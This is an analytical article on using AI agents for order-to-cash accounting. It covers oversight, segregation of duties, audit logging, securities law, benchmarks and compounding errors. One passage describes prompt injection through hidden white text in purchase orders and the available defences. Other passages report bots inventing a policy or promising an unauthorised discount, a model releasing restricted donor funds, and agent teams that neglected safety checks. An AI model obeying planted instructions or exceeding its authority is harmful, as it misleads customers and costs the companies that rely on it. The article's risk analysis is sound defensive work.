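In the product's launch post, employees describe extending trust less carefully. One in operations recalls checking on the bots every 15 minutes at first, then later leaving them to work. Another, in sales, showed a bot a workflow once and now trusts it to run forever, "without me verifying and reviewing". SpaceXAI chose these remarks to promote the product, so they may not be typical, but they show how easily a user's confidence can replace a test. An occasional mistake in a sales follow-up may do little harm, but confidence alone would be a poor basis for letting a bot send invoices.

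### Approving 204 tickets in ten minutes

The company's customer support team also lets one person approve many actions at once. Bowie and Hopkinson (2026) describe a bot called IncidentSweep in *Using Grok Bot to detect and respond to incidents*. The bot finds the support tickets connected with a fault and closes them in an approved batch. On 18 September 2026, it closed 204 tickets in about ten minutes while a support engineer reviewed and approved the batch.

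Ten minutes allows just under three seconds per ticket, which is too little time to read a customer's complaint properly and judge the reply. The engineer more likely checked the common reply, how the bot had selected the tickets, and perhaps a few examples. That can be reasonable when one fault has caused all the complaints and they need the same answer. Previously, the team could either answer the tickets individually over several hours or use a bulk macro, a ready-made reply sent to many people, which gave it much less control over who received the message.

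The danger is a ticket that resembles the others but also raises a different problem. One customer may report the fault and add that the company has charged them twice. Suppose four of the 204 tickets are like this, and the engineer reads 20 chosen at random. The chance that none of the four is among those 20 is:

184/204 × 183/203 × 182/202 × 181/201 ≈ 0.66

So about two times in three, the engineer would see 20 suitable tickets and approve the batch with all four mistakes in it. Reading all 204 would give the engineer a better chance of catching them, but people are not very good at finding rare errors. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects in pictures, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture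 in a hundred did. Reading tickets is a different task, but if the same effect applies, each remaining mistake becomes harder to spot as a bot improves.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of how people supervise automated systems. It found that both experts and beginners monitor a system less well when other tasks compete for their attention. A Billing Lead who approves invoices between meetings is in a similar position. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are unable to provide the oversight such policies expect of them.

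A batch of invoices would be harder to check than the tickets were. The customers may have different prices, discounts and start dates, so checking one invoice doesn't help much with the next. To help the reviewer find the invoices worth reading, the bot could put the relevant contract clause beside each price, and ordinary software could sort the invoices by how much each had changed since the previous month. A reviewer with ten minutes could then read the five that had changed most. For expense reports, Cursor similarly recommends that the bot cite the policy behind every exception and produce totals that match the source.

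### Mistakes that look routine

The hardest mistakes to catch are those that give the bot no reason to stop. Suppose a customer negotiates a lower price in June, and a salesperson saves the signed amendment in the wrong folder. In July, Billing Bot reads the original contract, which is clear, and prepares an invoice at the old price. No written rule applies to an ordinary invoice for an existing customer, and auto-review classes it as a normal action. Asking the bot whether it is sure would probably not help, since every document it has read supports the price. The missed discount described earlier could get through in the same way.

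People who rely on a system to alert them are also worse at noticing what it misses. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that alerted them to events needing a response but missed a few. Students without the aid responded correctly to the missed events 97% of the time, compared with 59% for students who had it, though both groups could see the instruments that showed them. Accounting differs from a flight simulation, but accountants may have less chance to notice what a bot misses, because if it passes on only difficult cases, they may never look at an invoice it classified as easy.

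The number of cases a bot hands over is a poor measure of its accuracy. If it prepares 500 invoices and asks a person about five, the other 495 may all be correct, or 40 of them may be wrong. Complaints reveal only some of the errors, because undercharged customers have no reason to write in.

A department can find out more by checking some of the invoices the bot did not ask about. Suppose ten of 500 invoices are wrong each month, and an accountant compares 50 random ones with the full set of signed documents. The accountant has about a 65% chance of finding at least one error in the first month, and about a 96% chance over three months. The comparison has to include a new search for amendments, because an accountant who used only the documents the bot had found would approve the July invoice too.

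## Do accounting's safeguards against error and fraud still hold?

Checking a sample of invoices can find honest mistakes, but an employee who changes records on purpose may know which ones a colleague will check. An accounts department's main defence against this is segregation of duties, the rule that no one person should authorise, record and handle the same money. The rule also helps catch honest errors, since a second person working from different documents may notice what the first missed.

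### Four jobs to keep apart

Accountants usually give four jobs involving money that customers owe to different people. One person authorises anything that reduces a debt, such as a credit note or a write-off, which removes a debt the company no longer expects to collect. A second records payments in the customer's account. A third handles the money, for example by banking cheques or sending refunds. A fourth does the reconciliation, comparing the company's records with the bank's and looking into any difference.

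Suppose a clerk opens the post and can also write off small debts. A customer sends a cheque for $4,000. The clerk steals it and writes off the invoice as uncollectable. The customer gets no reminder because the invoice is closed, and the reconciliation shows nothing wrong because neither the bank nor the company recorded the cheque. If a manager had to approve the write-off, the manager might ask why a reliable customer had suddenly stopped paying.

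Most business customers now pay electronically, so nobody at the seller touches the money. Someone there can still control where it goes, for example by choosing the bank details on an invoice or sending refunds. Suppose a customer pays a $12,000 invoice twice by mistake. A clerk who both records payments and issues refunds could refund the second payment to the clerk's own bank account. The company's records and the bank's would both show a $12,000 refund. To find the theft, someone would have to compare the account that received the refund with the one the customer paid from.

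### Where the five bots fit

The table classifies each bot by the job that Bains and colleagues describe. The last column lists powers that a careful company would withhold from that bot, whether or not SpaceXSI has done so.

| Bot | Part in controlling the money | Powers to keep elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Provisioning Bot | Creates the customer's account | Setting prices and credit limits |
| Billing Bot | Records what the customer owes | Recording payments, changing the seller's bank details |
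| Billing Support Bot | Explains invoices and requests corrections | Authorising credit notes |
| Cash Applications Bot | Records what the customer has paid | Sending refunds, writing off all but tiny differences |
| Collections Bot | Asks for payment | Recording payments, writing off debts |

None of the five bots has reconciliation as its main job. SpaceX's job advertisements suggest that people outside billing and collections do it. The billing version of *Sr. Accountant, AI Operations* lists revenue accounting and collections as separate groups that the employee would work with. In the collections version, the employee would supply information for the monthly and quarterly close but doesn't appear to run it.

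Under the organisation chart, the Collections and Support Lead is responsible for both Cash Applications Bot and Collections Bot. This is risky because reminders can reveal a theft when a customer who has already paid replies with proof. Someone who controls both the payment records and the reminders can stop that reminder from going out. The Billing Lead has a milder conflict, because that person is responsible for both the invoices and the answers to complaints about them.

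Companies often put two human teams under one manager, which can be acceptable if the manager can't personally change both teams' records and someone else reviews the results. With human staff, a dishonest manager also has to persuade two clerks to help, and either may refuse or report it. With bots, two plausible instructions might be enough. A language model may reject an openly dishonest request but accept "this customer has a new bank account for refunds", because that is an ordinary message in an accounts department.

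Replacing clerks with bots removes some temptation to steal, since a bot has no debts and no use for stolen money. The risk moves to the people who can instruct the bots or use their logins. There are fewer of these people than there were clerks, but each can affect many more transactions.

### Are separate bots separate enough?

Separating duties requires separate access, but one person's bots share a computer and its logins. SpaceXSI said at the launch in August that the bots worked side by side "without getting separate security boundaries", and Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* now include the same warning. If someone created one personal bot to record payments and another to send refunds, both would have the same logins.

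The computer a Team Bot uses depends on where the conversation takes place. According to SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* (last updated 12 November), when a colleague messages a Team Bot privately, it usually works on that colleague's own cloud computer. It also uses the colleague's connected accounts, after asking. In Slack channels and group chats, each Team Bot has one computer of its own.

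So whether Cash Applications Bot and Collections Bot share a computer depends on how the Collections and Support Lead contacts them. If the lead messages them privately, both will usually work on the lead's computer, with whatever logins are open there. If the lead writes to them in a Slack channel, they'll work on two different computers.

One important safeguard, the accounting software's limits on each user, still holds when a bot works under a colleague's login. SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security* explains that a bot acts as the signed-in person and can never have more access than that person. If the software doesn't let the lead issue refunds, a bot using the lead's login can't issue them either. Software that requires a second user to approve a credit note will still require that approval when a bot enters the note.

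A company keeps much of its protection if it has set its staff's permissions carefully, but less if it has relied on habit. For example, a clerk may be able to open the refund screen but never do so because refunds are someone else's job. A bot with the same login has no such habit unless somebody writes it into the instructions.

Shared logins weaken the safeguard. If an administrator turns on the Allow Shared Logins setting, a Team Bot's manager can connect an application through the manager's own account for everyone who uses the bot. A clerk with no authority to write off debts could then ask the bot to write one off, and the accounting software would record the write-off as the manager's. The setting is off by default, and SpaceXSI recommends leaving it off unless everyone should act through one manager's account.

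Even without that setting, any secrets (stored passwords or keys), apps and files that the owner or a manager adds to a Team Bot are available in every colleague's chat with it. If a manager adds a key to the company's payment service so that one clerk can look up transactions, the bot can use that key for all its other users too. A separate feature, Team Secrets, is narrower. It supplies keys to the scripts that set up the bots' computers, not directly to the bots. But if a script saves a key on someone's computer, every bot that person runs can reach it.

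More people in the company may also be able to talk to a bot than the finance department expects. When a company shares a Team Bot with its whole organisation, a setting that is on by default can let other members of its Slack workspace use the bot, even if they have no linked account. An engineer might then be able to ask Billing Bot about a customer's invoice. Sharing each accounting bot only with named people or groups avoids this.

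Auto-review doesn't fully close these gaps. In chats where nobody can answer an approval request, Team Bots run without Auto-review unless an administrator has enforced it. Enforcement is off by default, so a finance department would need to turn it on before letting a bot work unattended.

The safeguards also depend on who can change a bot's instructions, since one sentence added to Billing Bot's description could change thousands of invoices. Companies commonly require programmers who maintain accounting software to get someone else's approval before changing the live version. Similarly, a person outside billing could approve each new version of the bot's instructions and keep the old one. Cursor's audit log covers events such as creating a bot, changing access and setting up routines, but its list of events doesn't mention edits to a bot's description.

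The cleanest way to separate the bots is to give each its own user account, as a company would for a new employee. SpaceXSI advises customers to create a separate Cursor user for any work that needs its own computer and logins. A company could create one user for cash application and another for collections, then give each only the permissions its job needs in the accounting software. This would be less convenient, but the separation would no longer depend on which chat window somebody used.

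### Bots that make the same mistake

Even completely separate bots may misread a contract in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two bots running on the same model would presumably do so at least as often.

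Suppose Provisioning Bot misreads 200 of 10,000 contracts, or 2%, and Billing Bot then reads the same contracts. If Billing Bot also misreads 2%, independently of Provisioning Bot, it will miss only four of the 200 mistakes. But if a confusing clause misleads both bots in half of those 200 contracts, 100 mistakes will get past the second check.

Using a different model for the second check would help somewhat, but Grok Bot's customers can't arrange it. SpaceXSI chooses its own model or an outside supplier's for each request, and the mix can change. A company that wants a more independent check has to get it from a person or from ordinary software. For example, a simple program can multiply the price by the number of seats, if someone has entered the right price.

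### What an auditor can see

To test a safeguard, an auditor picks some transactions and asks for evidence. For a credit note, this would include who prepared it, who approved it, and what the approver looked at. The auditor also needs to know whether the company followed the same process every time, since one well-documented approval proves little about the others.

When Grok Bot came out in August, Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the research firm The Futurum Group, warned that a bot signs in to applications as an employee does, so its actions look human in the audit trail. Signing in this way also bypasses the API, where technical staff normally limit what a program can do and record what it did. Ashley advised companies not to use the bots for real work until they limit each bot's login separately and log every action.

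SpaceXSI presents the same design as an advantage because "every action stays attributable to a named member". If the accounting software shows that the Billing Lead issued a credit note at 10:32, the company knows whom to ask about it. But the entry doesn't show whether the lead read the contract, pressed "Allow once" without looking, or was away while a routine ran.

Anthropic, which makes the competing Claude agents, recommends giving its agent a dedicated account in each service. The service then logs the agent's work separately, and a company using the agent can withdraw its access without affecting anyone else's. SpaceXSI also suggests service accounts, which belong to a program instead of a person, where an application supports them. For accounting, a separate account seems clearly better than an employee's login, provided a named person remains responsible for it.

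SpaceXSI added audit controls with the enterprise release in September, and the product now has two kinds of record. The audit log shows administrative events, such as someone giving a colleague access to a bot. Action Recording shows what the bots did, including the applications they used, web pages they opened and messages they sent. It also records whether Auto-review, a person or another automatic check allowed each action.

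With Action Recording, an auditor can compare the 10:32 entry in the accounting software with the bot's activity at the same time. This answers much of Ashley's objection, but the feature is off by default and only Enterprise customers can use it. It also leaves out message contents and the details sent to applications. An auditor could see that the bot successfully used the billing program and that a person approved it, but would have to look up the amount in the billing program.

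When a bot works by clicking and typing on a screen, it leaves even less evidence. The recording includes the length of the session and the number of actions and screenshots, but not the screenshots themselves, the clicks or the typed text. It could show that a bot spent four minutes in a customer's payment portal without showing what the bot entered there. This is another reason to prefer a direct connection for accounting work.

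Cursor keeps these recordings for 90 days. If an auditor arrived in early January to test a year's credit notes, the recordings from January to September would be gone. A company can avoid this by continuously exporting the events to its own storage. An earlier copy of SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* also described an optional export of prompts, replies and the data exchanged with some connected apps. The November version doesn't describe it, so a customer should confirm this export is still available before designing an audit around it.

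Chats are poor evidence of approval. A Team Bot's owner and managers can't see colleagues' private chats with it, and an Enterprise administrator can have messages deleted after as little as 30 days. An approval entered in the accounting software is much better evidence because the amount, approver and time are in one permanent record.

Consistency is the hardest requirement for a language model to meet. An ordinary program that blocks one duplicate invoice number will block the next, until someone changes the program. AS 2201, the American auditing standard for internal control, therefore lets auditors rely partly on earlier tests of a fully automated control if they can show it hasn't changed. A language model may treat two nearly identical contracts differently. SpaceXSI can also change the models behind Grok Bot, and its usage records don't show which model handled a request. An auditor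 would probably have to test samples of a bot's work from throughout the year, as they would a clerk's, or rely on a fixed check applied afterward.

### What the law requires of SpaceX

SpaceX is a listed company, so its chief executive and finance chief must personally certify every quarterly and annual report. Among other things, they state that to their knowledge the report contains no materially false statement and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. This requirement comes from section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom.

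The officers must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about "any fraud, whether or not material" that involves managers or other employees with a significant role in internal control. If a Collections Lead used a bot to steal $12,000, the officers would have to disclose the theft once they knew of it, even though the amount would be tiny for SpaceX. Under section 906, an officer who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the law's requirements can face a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison, but an accidental error by a bot wouldn't meet that test.

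Section 404 concerns internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that keep published accounts free of material error and fraud. Management must assess these procedures every year and publish its conclusion. At a company as large as SpaceX, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, lets newly listed companies leave both the assessment and the auditor's opinion out of their first annual report. SpaceX went public in 2026. If its financial year is the calendar year, it can omit them from its 2026 report but must include them in its 2027 report, due in early 2028. Both would describe the controls as of 31 December 2027, a little over 13 months after the accounting bots were announced.

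Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act already requires a company with listed shares to keep accurate books in reasonable detail, and to have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's general or specific authorisation. A standing rule that lets Billing Bot send plain renewals could count as general authorisation. The company would need to be able to show what the rule was and that the bot stayed within it.

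Management has to judge its controls against a recognised framework. Most American companies use the one from COSO, a committee of five accounting and finance associations. Under that framework, companies are supposed to segregate duties or, where that isn't practical, find another control to make up for it. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies the framework to the technology behind products like Grok Bot. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors, published a staff report on generative AI in July 2024. The audit firms its staff spoke to said employees remained responsible for work they did with these tools.

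The most serious finding under section 404 is a material weakness, which AS 2201 defines as a deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will go uncaught. So a company can have a material weakness without having published a wrong figure. The missed $840 discount from the earlier example would be immaterial beside SpaceXSI's quarterly revenue of $7.56 billion, but if a bot misread the same discount clause in every contract that contained it, the total could be large, and an auditor would want to know which control would have caught the error.

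If people handle the few very large data centre leases behind much of that revenue, the bots' share of the accounts may be too small for a mistake to be material. Order-to-cash for ordinary customers would then be a reasonable place for SpaceX to begin, well before the first formal assessment.

### Attacks from outside

Fraud also comes from people outside the company. In one common kind, criminals pose as a supplier and tell a customer that the supplier's bank details have changed. The customer pays the criminals, and the real supplier sees only an overdue invoice. In 2024, the FBI received reports of about $2.8 billion in losses from business email compromise, the broader category that includes this fraud.

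Collections Bot could make it easier or harder to deceive customers with false payment reminders. Customers who are used to automatic reminders may trust a false one that looks the same. But if the bot always uses the same address and never announces new bank details by email, customers have a simple way to recognise a fake. Fraudsters can also write to the seller, for instance by claiming to have overpaid and asking for a refund. The usual protection against both is to phone a known contact on a number already on file before changing any bank details.

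Incoming documents can also contain instructions meant for the bot. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that text hidden in material such as a web page could change the behavior of an application built on a language model. A purchase order might contain instructions in white text on a white background, which a person would not see. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that this problem may never go away completely, because language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data.

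Grok Bot has several partial defences besides Auto-review. Enterprise customers can have their own security server check each request to the model, including text from web pages and applications. At first, this feature only records what it would have blocked, until someone switches it to blocking. Restricting which websites the bots can reach also helps, but by default a list of permitted websites doesn't cover connected apps, and SpaceXSI describes the alternative, a list of blocked sites, as "best effort". The strongest protection is to give a bot that reads strangers' documents no power to send refunds or change bank details, because it can then do much less harm if hidden text misleads it.

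A bot can give a customer a wrong answer without being attacked. In April 2025, before SpaceX bought Cursor, the company's AI support bot told users that a new policy limited them to one device. No such policy existed, and some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. An accounting bot might make a similar mistake by promising a customer a discount or another month to pay.

Such a promise can cost the seller money. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The decision doesn't bind American courts, and a business contract may exclude informal promises, but a seller would be unwise to rely on blaming its bot.

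### Who pays for a bot's mistake?

Under Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, a company that uses Grok Bot bears almost all the risk. It is "solely responsible" for what the bots do, even if nobody intended or authorised the action. The provider accepts liability only for harm directly caused by its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If a bot misread a discount and undercharged a customer by $50,000, and the customer refused to pay the difference, the company would almost certainly bear the loss.

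The terms describe approvals and automatic reviews as "aids only", and the provider isn't liable if they fail to stop an action. Customers also promise to use appropriate human review before letting a bot send outside communications, make financial transactions, delete data or change permissions. An invoice is an outside communication, so this promise covers much of order-to-cash. Checking a sample of routine invoices might count as "appropriate" review, but a customer that checked nothing would have a weak case against the provider.

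Collecting debts by telephone carries an additional risk. When Grok Bot makes a call, the company using it is legally the caller and may call only people who have agreed to hear from it. If a call leads to a claim against Grok Bot's provider, the company has to cover the cost. Someone who signs a contract that gives a telephone number for billing questions may not have agreed to automated calls about a debt, so the company should settle whether it has consent before its collections bot calls anyone.

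These terms divide the risk between the provider and the business that uses the bots. That business's customers can still dispute a wrong invoice or claim for a service closed by mistake. SpaceXSI's accounting department belongs to the same group as the provider of its bots, so SpaceX has no outside supplier to share a loss with and bears any loss itself unless its insurance covers the mistake.

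## How well can AI agents do this work?

The benefit Bains and colleagues report is more work without matching growth in headcount, which doesn't measure the quality of that work. A department can send twice as many invoices and still do worse if more of them are wrong.

### What would count as evidence

Five measures would give a fair picture of how well the bots work. A department would need to consider them together, because it could improve its score on any one of them without doing better work.

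| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Correct invoices | Share that match the signed contract when an accountant recalculates a random sample | Counting complaints instead would miss customers who paid too little |
| Payments matched without help | Share that the bot records against the right invoices with nobody stepping in | A bot can raise the number of matches by guessing |
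| Days to collect | Average time from invoice to payment | A change in the mix of customers can move it |
| Disputes | Disputed invoices per 1,000 sent | It falls if the bot undercharges people |
| Errors found later | Corrections, counted in the month of the original mistake | Recent months look best because their errors have yet to surface |

Each figure needs to be compared with the same figure from before the bots started. A fair comparison is harder than usual at SpaceXSI because a few huge data centre leases account for much of the recent growth. If the average time to collect payment fell from 45 days to 35, the cause might be the bots or one large tenant that pays promptly. Comparing only ordinary subscriptions before and after would be fairer. Better still, the department could leave some randomly chosen customers with human staff for a few months as a comparison.

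Small improvements also take a lot of data to detect. Suppose staff got 98% of invoices right and Billing Bot gets 99% right, which would halve the number of errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, an accountant would need to check about 2,300 invoices from each period. A sample of 50 from either period would probably contain at most one error.

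The figures should also include staff effort. In *What building an AI-native finance function taught me* (2026), Sarah Friar, finance chief of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, advises companies to count employee time, review and rework in the cost of what AI produces. By this standard, a bot that matches 90% of payments is much less impressive if someone then rechecks every match.

### Tests on bookkeeping

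In 2025, Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, released AccountingBench, an early realistic test. They had language models close the books of a real software company, using a year of its financial data, and compared the results with those of a certified public accountant. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* reports that after the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. The balances became less accurate in later months. Each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so a payment recorded wrongly in January is still wrong in June unless somebody corrects it.

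Those models are now well out of date, and newer ones do well on short questions. The accounting software company DualEntry tested models on 101 such questions, and the best of the first 19 scored 77.3%, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. By late August 2026, SpaceXSI's Grok 4.5 ranked first of 42 models with 84.2%, according to DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*. In April, ERP News reported scores above 90% for classifying transactions and writing journal entries, the basic records in a ledger, but much lower scores for the month-end close.

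The test has few questions on the work the five bots do. DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* lists 12 questions on accounts receivable, the money customers owe, and 12 on bank reconciliation. One more correct answer in either category raises a model's score in that category by about eight percentage points.

Some models already beat people at the simplest tasks. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* describes a test in which models and outsourced accountants classified the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses, with independent accountants supplying the right answers. Digits sells a ledger that classifies transactions automatically, and it included its own product in the test. The result is still believable, since the work is repetitive and each transaction can mostly be classified without looking at the others.

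### Whole tasks are much harder

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer pieces of work. Mercor, a recruitment and AI data company, built the test with Ramp. Forty-two accounting experts wrote 160 tasks set in ten invented companies at month-end. The agent gets a short request like one an accountant might receive from a manager. It then has to find the right files, seven or eight per task on average, and work with spreadsheets, PDFs and accounting software.

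The experts also wrote about 14 yes-or-no criteria for marking each task, such as whether the answer states the right total. Another language model marks the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human experts on 97% of the criteria. The main score is the share of criteria that a model meets, averaged over three attempts.

| Type of task | Tasks | Claude Fable 5 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
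| Reconciling two sets of records | 61 | 59.4% | 47.4% |
| Entering transactions, bills and invoices | 26 | 58.6% | 38.4% |
| Explaining differences from budget or earlier periods | 28 | 56.8% | 45.5% |
| Schedules and accruals (costs incurred but not yet billed) | 45 | 51.0% | 30.2% |
| All tasks | 160 | 56.4% | 40.8% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of the nine models, and Grok 4.5 came sixth. The tasks in the first two rows are closest to what SpaceXSI's bots do, because cash application is a form of reconciliation and billing involves entering invoices. Grok 4.5's score here was less than half its score on DualEntry's short questions, which suggests that knowing accounting rules is a small part of doing the work.

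A model can also meet most of a task's criteria and still get the task wrong. Every model attempted every task eight times. The most consistent one, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved only 2.6% of the tasks on all eight attempts, and for 58% of the tasks, no model succeeded on any attempt. A company that sends the same kind of invoice each month needs consistent results more than an occasional perfect one.

The models failed mostly at reasoning. Benchek and colleagues examined 74 poor attempts by the three best models, and none failed because of a mistake with a tool. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model may spot a discrepancy early and then leave it out of the final journal entry.

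One example closely resembles the missed discount in the invented $8,400 invoice. An invented law firm had recorded $23,500 of fees as an expense when it should have recorded them as an asset. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 found the relevant bills but never opened the addendum that specified how to treat them. It treated the zero balance in the asset account as evidence that nothing was wrong. It met 11 of the 24 criteria.

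These scores probably understate what agents can do with ordinary work. Mercor chose tasks on which three leading models had done badly, and left out any that required help from a person. Agents therefore couldn't earn credit for asking a sensible question, which is supposed to be one of the five bots' main safeguards. Mercor also sells training data to AI developers, so it benefits when a test shows how much their models still need to improve.

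The software around a model can also affect its score. Benchek and colleagues ran Grok 4.5 again in a setup modelled on Ramp's own, which blocks repeated commands and lets the model delegate smaller tasks. Grok 4.5's score rose from 40.8% to 48.3%, while the other models' scores barely changed. Grok Bot also gives its models tools, memory and saved skills, so they could perform differently than they would in a plain setup.

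### How much have the models improved?

Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* showed a top score of 71.5% in November, 15 points above July's. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* puts Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 about a point behind it. No Grok model was in the top five. Mercor cut the test from 160 tasks to 100 between July and November, so some of the rise may come from the change in tasks. The best models still completed only a small share of tasks fully on the first try.

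Other tests cover work that resembles parts of order-to-cash. The closest to answering billing questions is τ³-Banking, in which agents handle 97 customer-support tasks, including disputes, using about 700 linked policy documents. The best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 59.8%. SpaceXSI's models do comparatively well with contracts. Grok 4.7 led a test of negotiating software and service agreements, but scored only 49.5%.

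On GDPval, a test of office work from 44 occupations, Mercor gives Grok 4.6 a score of 86.0% on the public tasks and 61.8% on an extended set with new tasks that Mercor wrote. The second score may be lower because the new tasks are harder, or because developers can train on public tasks, deliberately or not. A company's own contracts are always new to the model.

*FORCE-Bench* (2026) is closer to collections work. It tests agents on questions about customers' balances, overdue invoices and collection letters in Dynamics 365 Finance, Microsoft's accounting software. An agent designed for that software scored 0.69 for the depth of its business briefings, barely ahead of the general-purpose GPT-5.5 at 0.67. The test doesn't grade the briefings' accuracy, though, and a detailed briefing with the wrong balance may be worse for a collector than no briefing.

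Models can still do very badly at specialised accounting. *FinBalance* (2026) tests whether they can turn invoices, bank statements and contracts into correct books. Six models scored between 0% and 21% on lease accounting. SpaceXSI would be wise not to let an agent account for its data centre leases unsupervised.

None of these tests measured Grok Bot itself. The product switches between models, so a score for Grok 4.5 or 4.7 is only a rough guide to how well Billing Bot performs.

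### Would ordinary software do better?

AI agents can apparently do some of this work. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) generated a year of accounts and tax filings for invented Brazilian companies and planted errors in them. They then priced each audit. A missed error cost the company the expected fine, and a false alarm cost it 250 reais for the time spent investigating.

A program with fixed rules beat every agent. On clean documents, its average loss was 108 reais per company, against 5,699 for the best agent. The gap narrowed on badly scanned documents because the program could not read the pages reliably. There, the program lost 4,937 reais and the agent lost 5,986.

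In a later round with 60 invented companies, Theodoro and Theodoro let an agent add its own findings to those of the fixed rules. The agent found nine more real errors but also raised 123 false alarms. They got a better result when the model only transcribed each page and the rules did the checking. This cost less than the combined approach at 54 companies and never cost more.

Theodoro and Theodoro call their results exploratory, and their test favors fixed rules because the planted errors came from a list of 19 kinds. In real work, nobody can list in advance every unusual clause a customer's lawyer will ask for. Fixed rules can also fail on trivial differences. When delivery stamps gave the month as a word instead of a number, the rule-based program missed all 15 errors that depended on them, and the agent caught all 15.

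The same division of labour would work for cash application. A model could extract the invoice numbers and amounts from a customer's untidy email, and an ordinary program could match them to the open invoices. The program would reject any list whose amounts didn't add up to the payment.

### How errors add up

If each of the five steps in order-to-cash is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is:

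0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90

Something would go wrong for nearly one customer in ten. To get all five steps right for 98% of customers, the department would have to get each step right about 99.6% of the time.

Over a year, a seller opens an account once but may repeat the other four steps every month, for a total of 49 steps. If each step has a 98% chance of being done correctly, only about 37% of customers would get through the year without a mistake. This estimate is pessimistic, because few customers have a billing question or need a reminder every month.

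Real chains can do better because later steps catch some earlier errors. If the customer, the staff or another bot found and corrected 60% of the mistakes at each step before they did any harm, each step's effective accuracy would rise from 98% to 99.2%. All five steps would then be right about 96% of the time. A simple check between steps could improve accuracy more than a slightly better model would.

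Errors can also do more damage than the simple sum suggests, because one can cause others. With independent errors, 1,000 customers and five steps each would produce about 100 wrong steps. If the first error for a customer makes every later step go wrong too, 90% of customers still have no errors, but the number of wrong steps almost triples, to about 292. The missed discount in the earlier example spread from billing to collections this way.

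A high average accuracy can hide poor service if the same errors keep recurring. A department can report 98% accuracy every month and still send one customer the same wrong invoice three months in a row, with a reminder after each. That customer would probably have accepted an apology for a single wrong invoice, but may start looking for another supplier after the third.

### What happens when agents work in teams?

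The calculation assumes that a bot does its own job as well in a team as it would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can become less careful when they share the work. The study compared single agents with teams of one manager agent and eight programming agents, all using the same Claude model. The manager divided the task into eight parts, one for each programmer, and the programmers could not message one another.

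In the main experiment, agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately made it impossible to meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between staying within the budget and saving lives. Treating 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

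Teams made worse choices than single agents, but the gap varied widely. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than five for the remaining two. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and team about 30 times, so the largest gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

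Averaged over the models, single agents outscored teams by 24 points. The researchers attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, notice the harm or try to fix it. After the researchers adjusted for those three behaviors, the gap shrank to four points.

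Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two models. The best remedy was for the manager to write down what the whole system had to achieve and to make one agent responsible for safety, with the power to change anyone's work.

The evidence was weaker on the other tasks. In a second experiment, agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. Teams did 3 to 17 points worse, and this time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the difference. On a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear for one older model but smaller or absent for most of the others.

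Like these teams, SpaceXSI's accounting team gives each bot a narrow job, and none of the five is responsible for whether a customer's whole account is right. After the missed discount, Cash Applications Bot and Collections Bot could each do their jobs correctly and the customer would still have the wrong bill.

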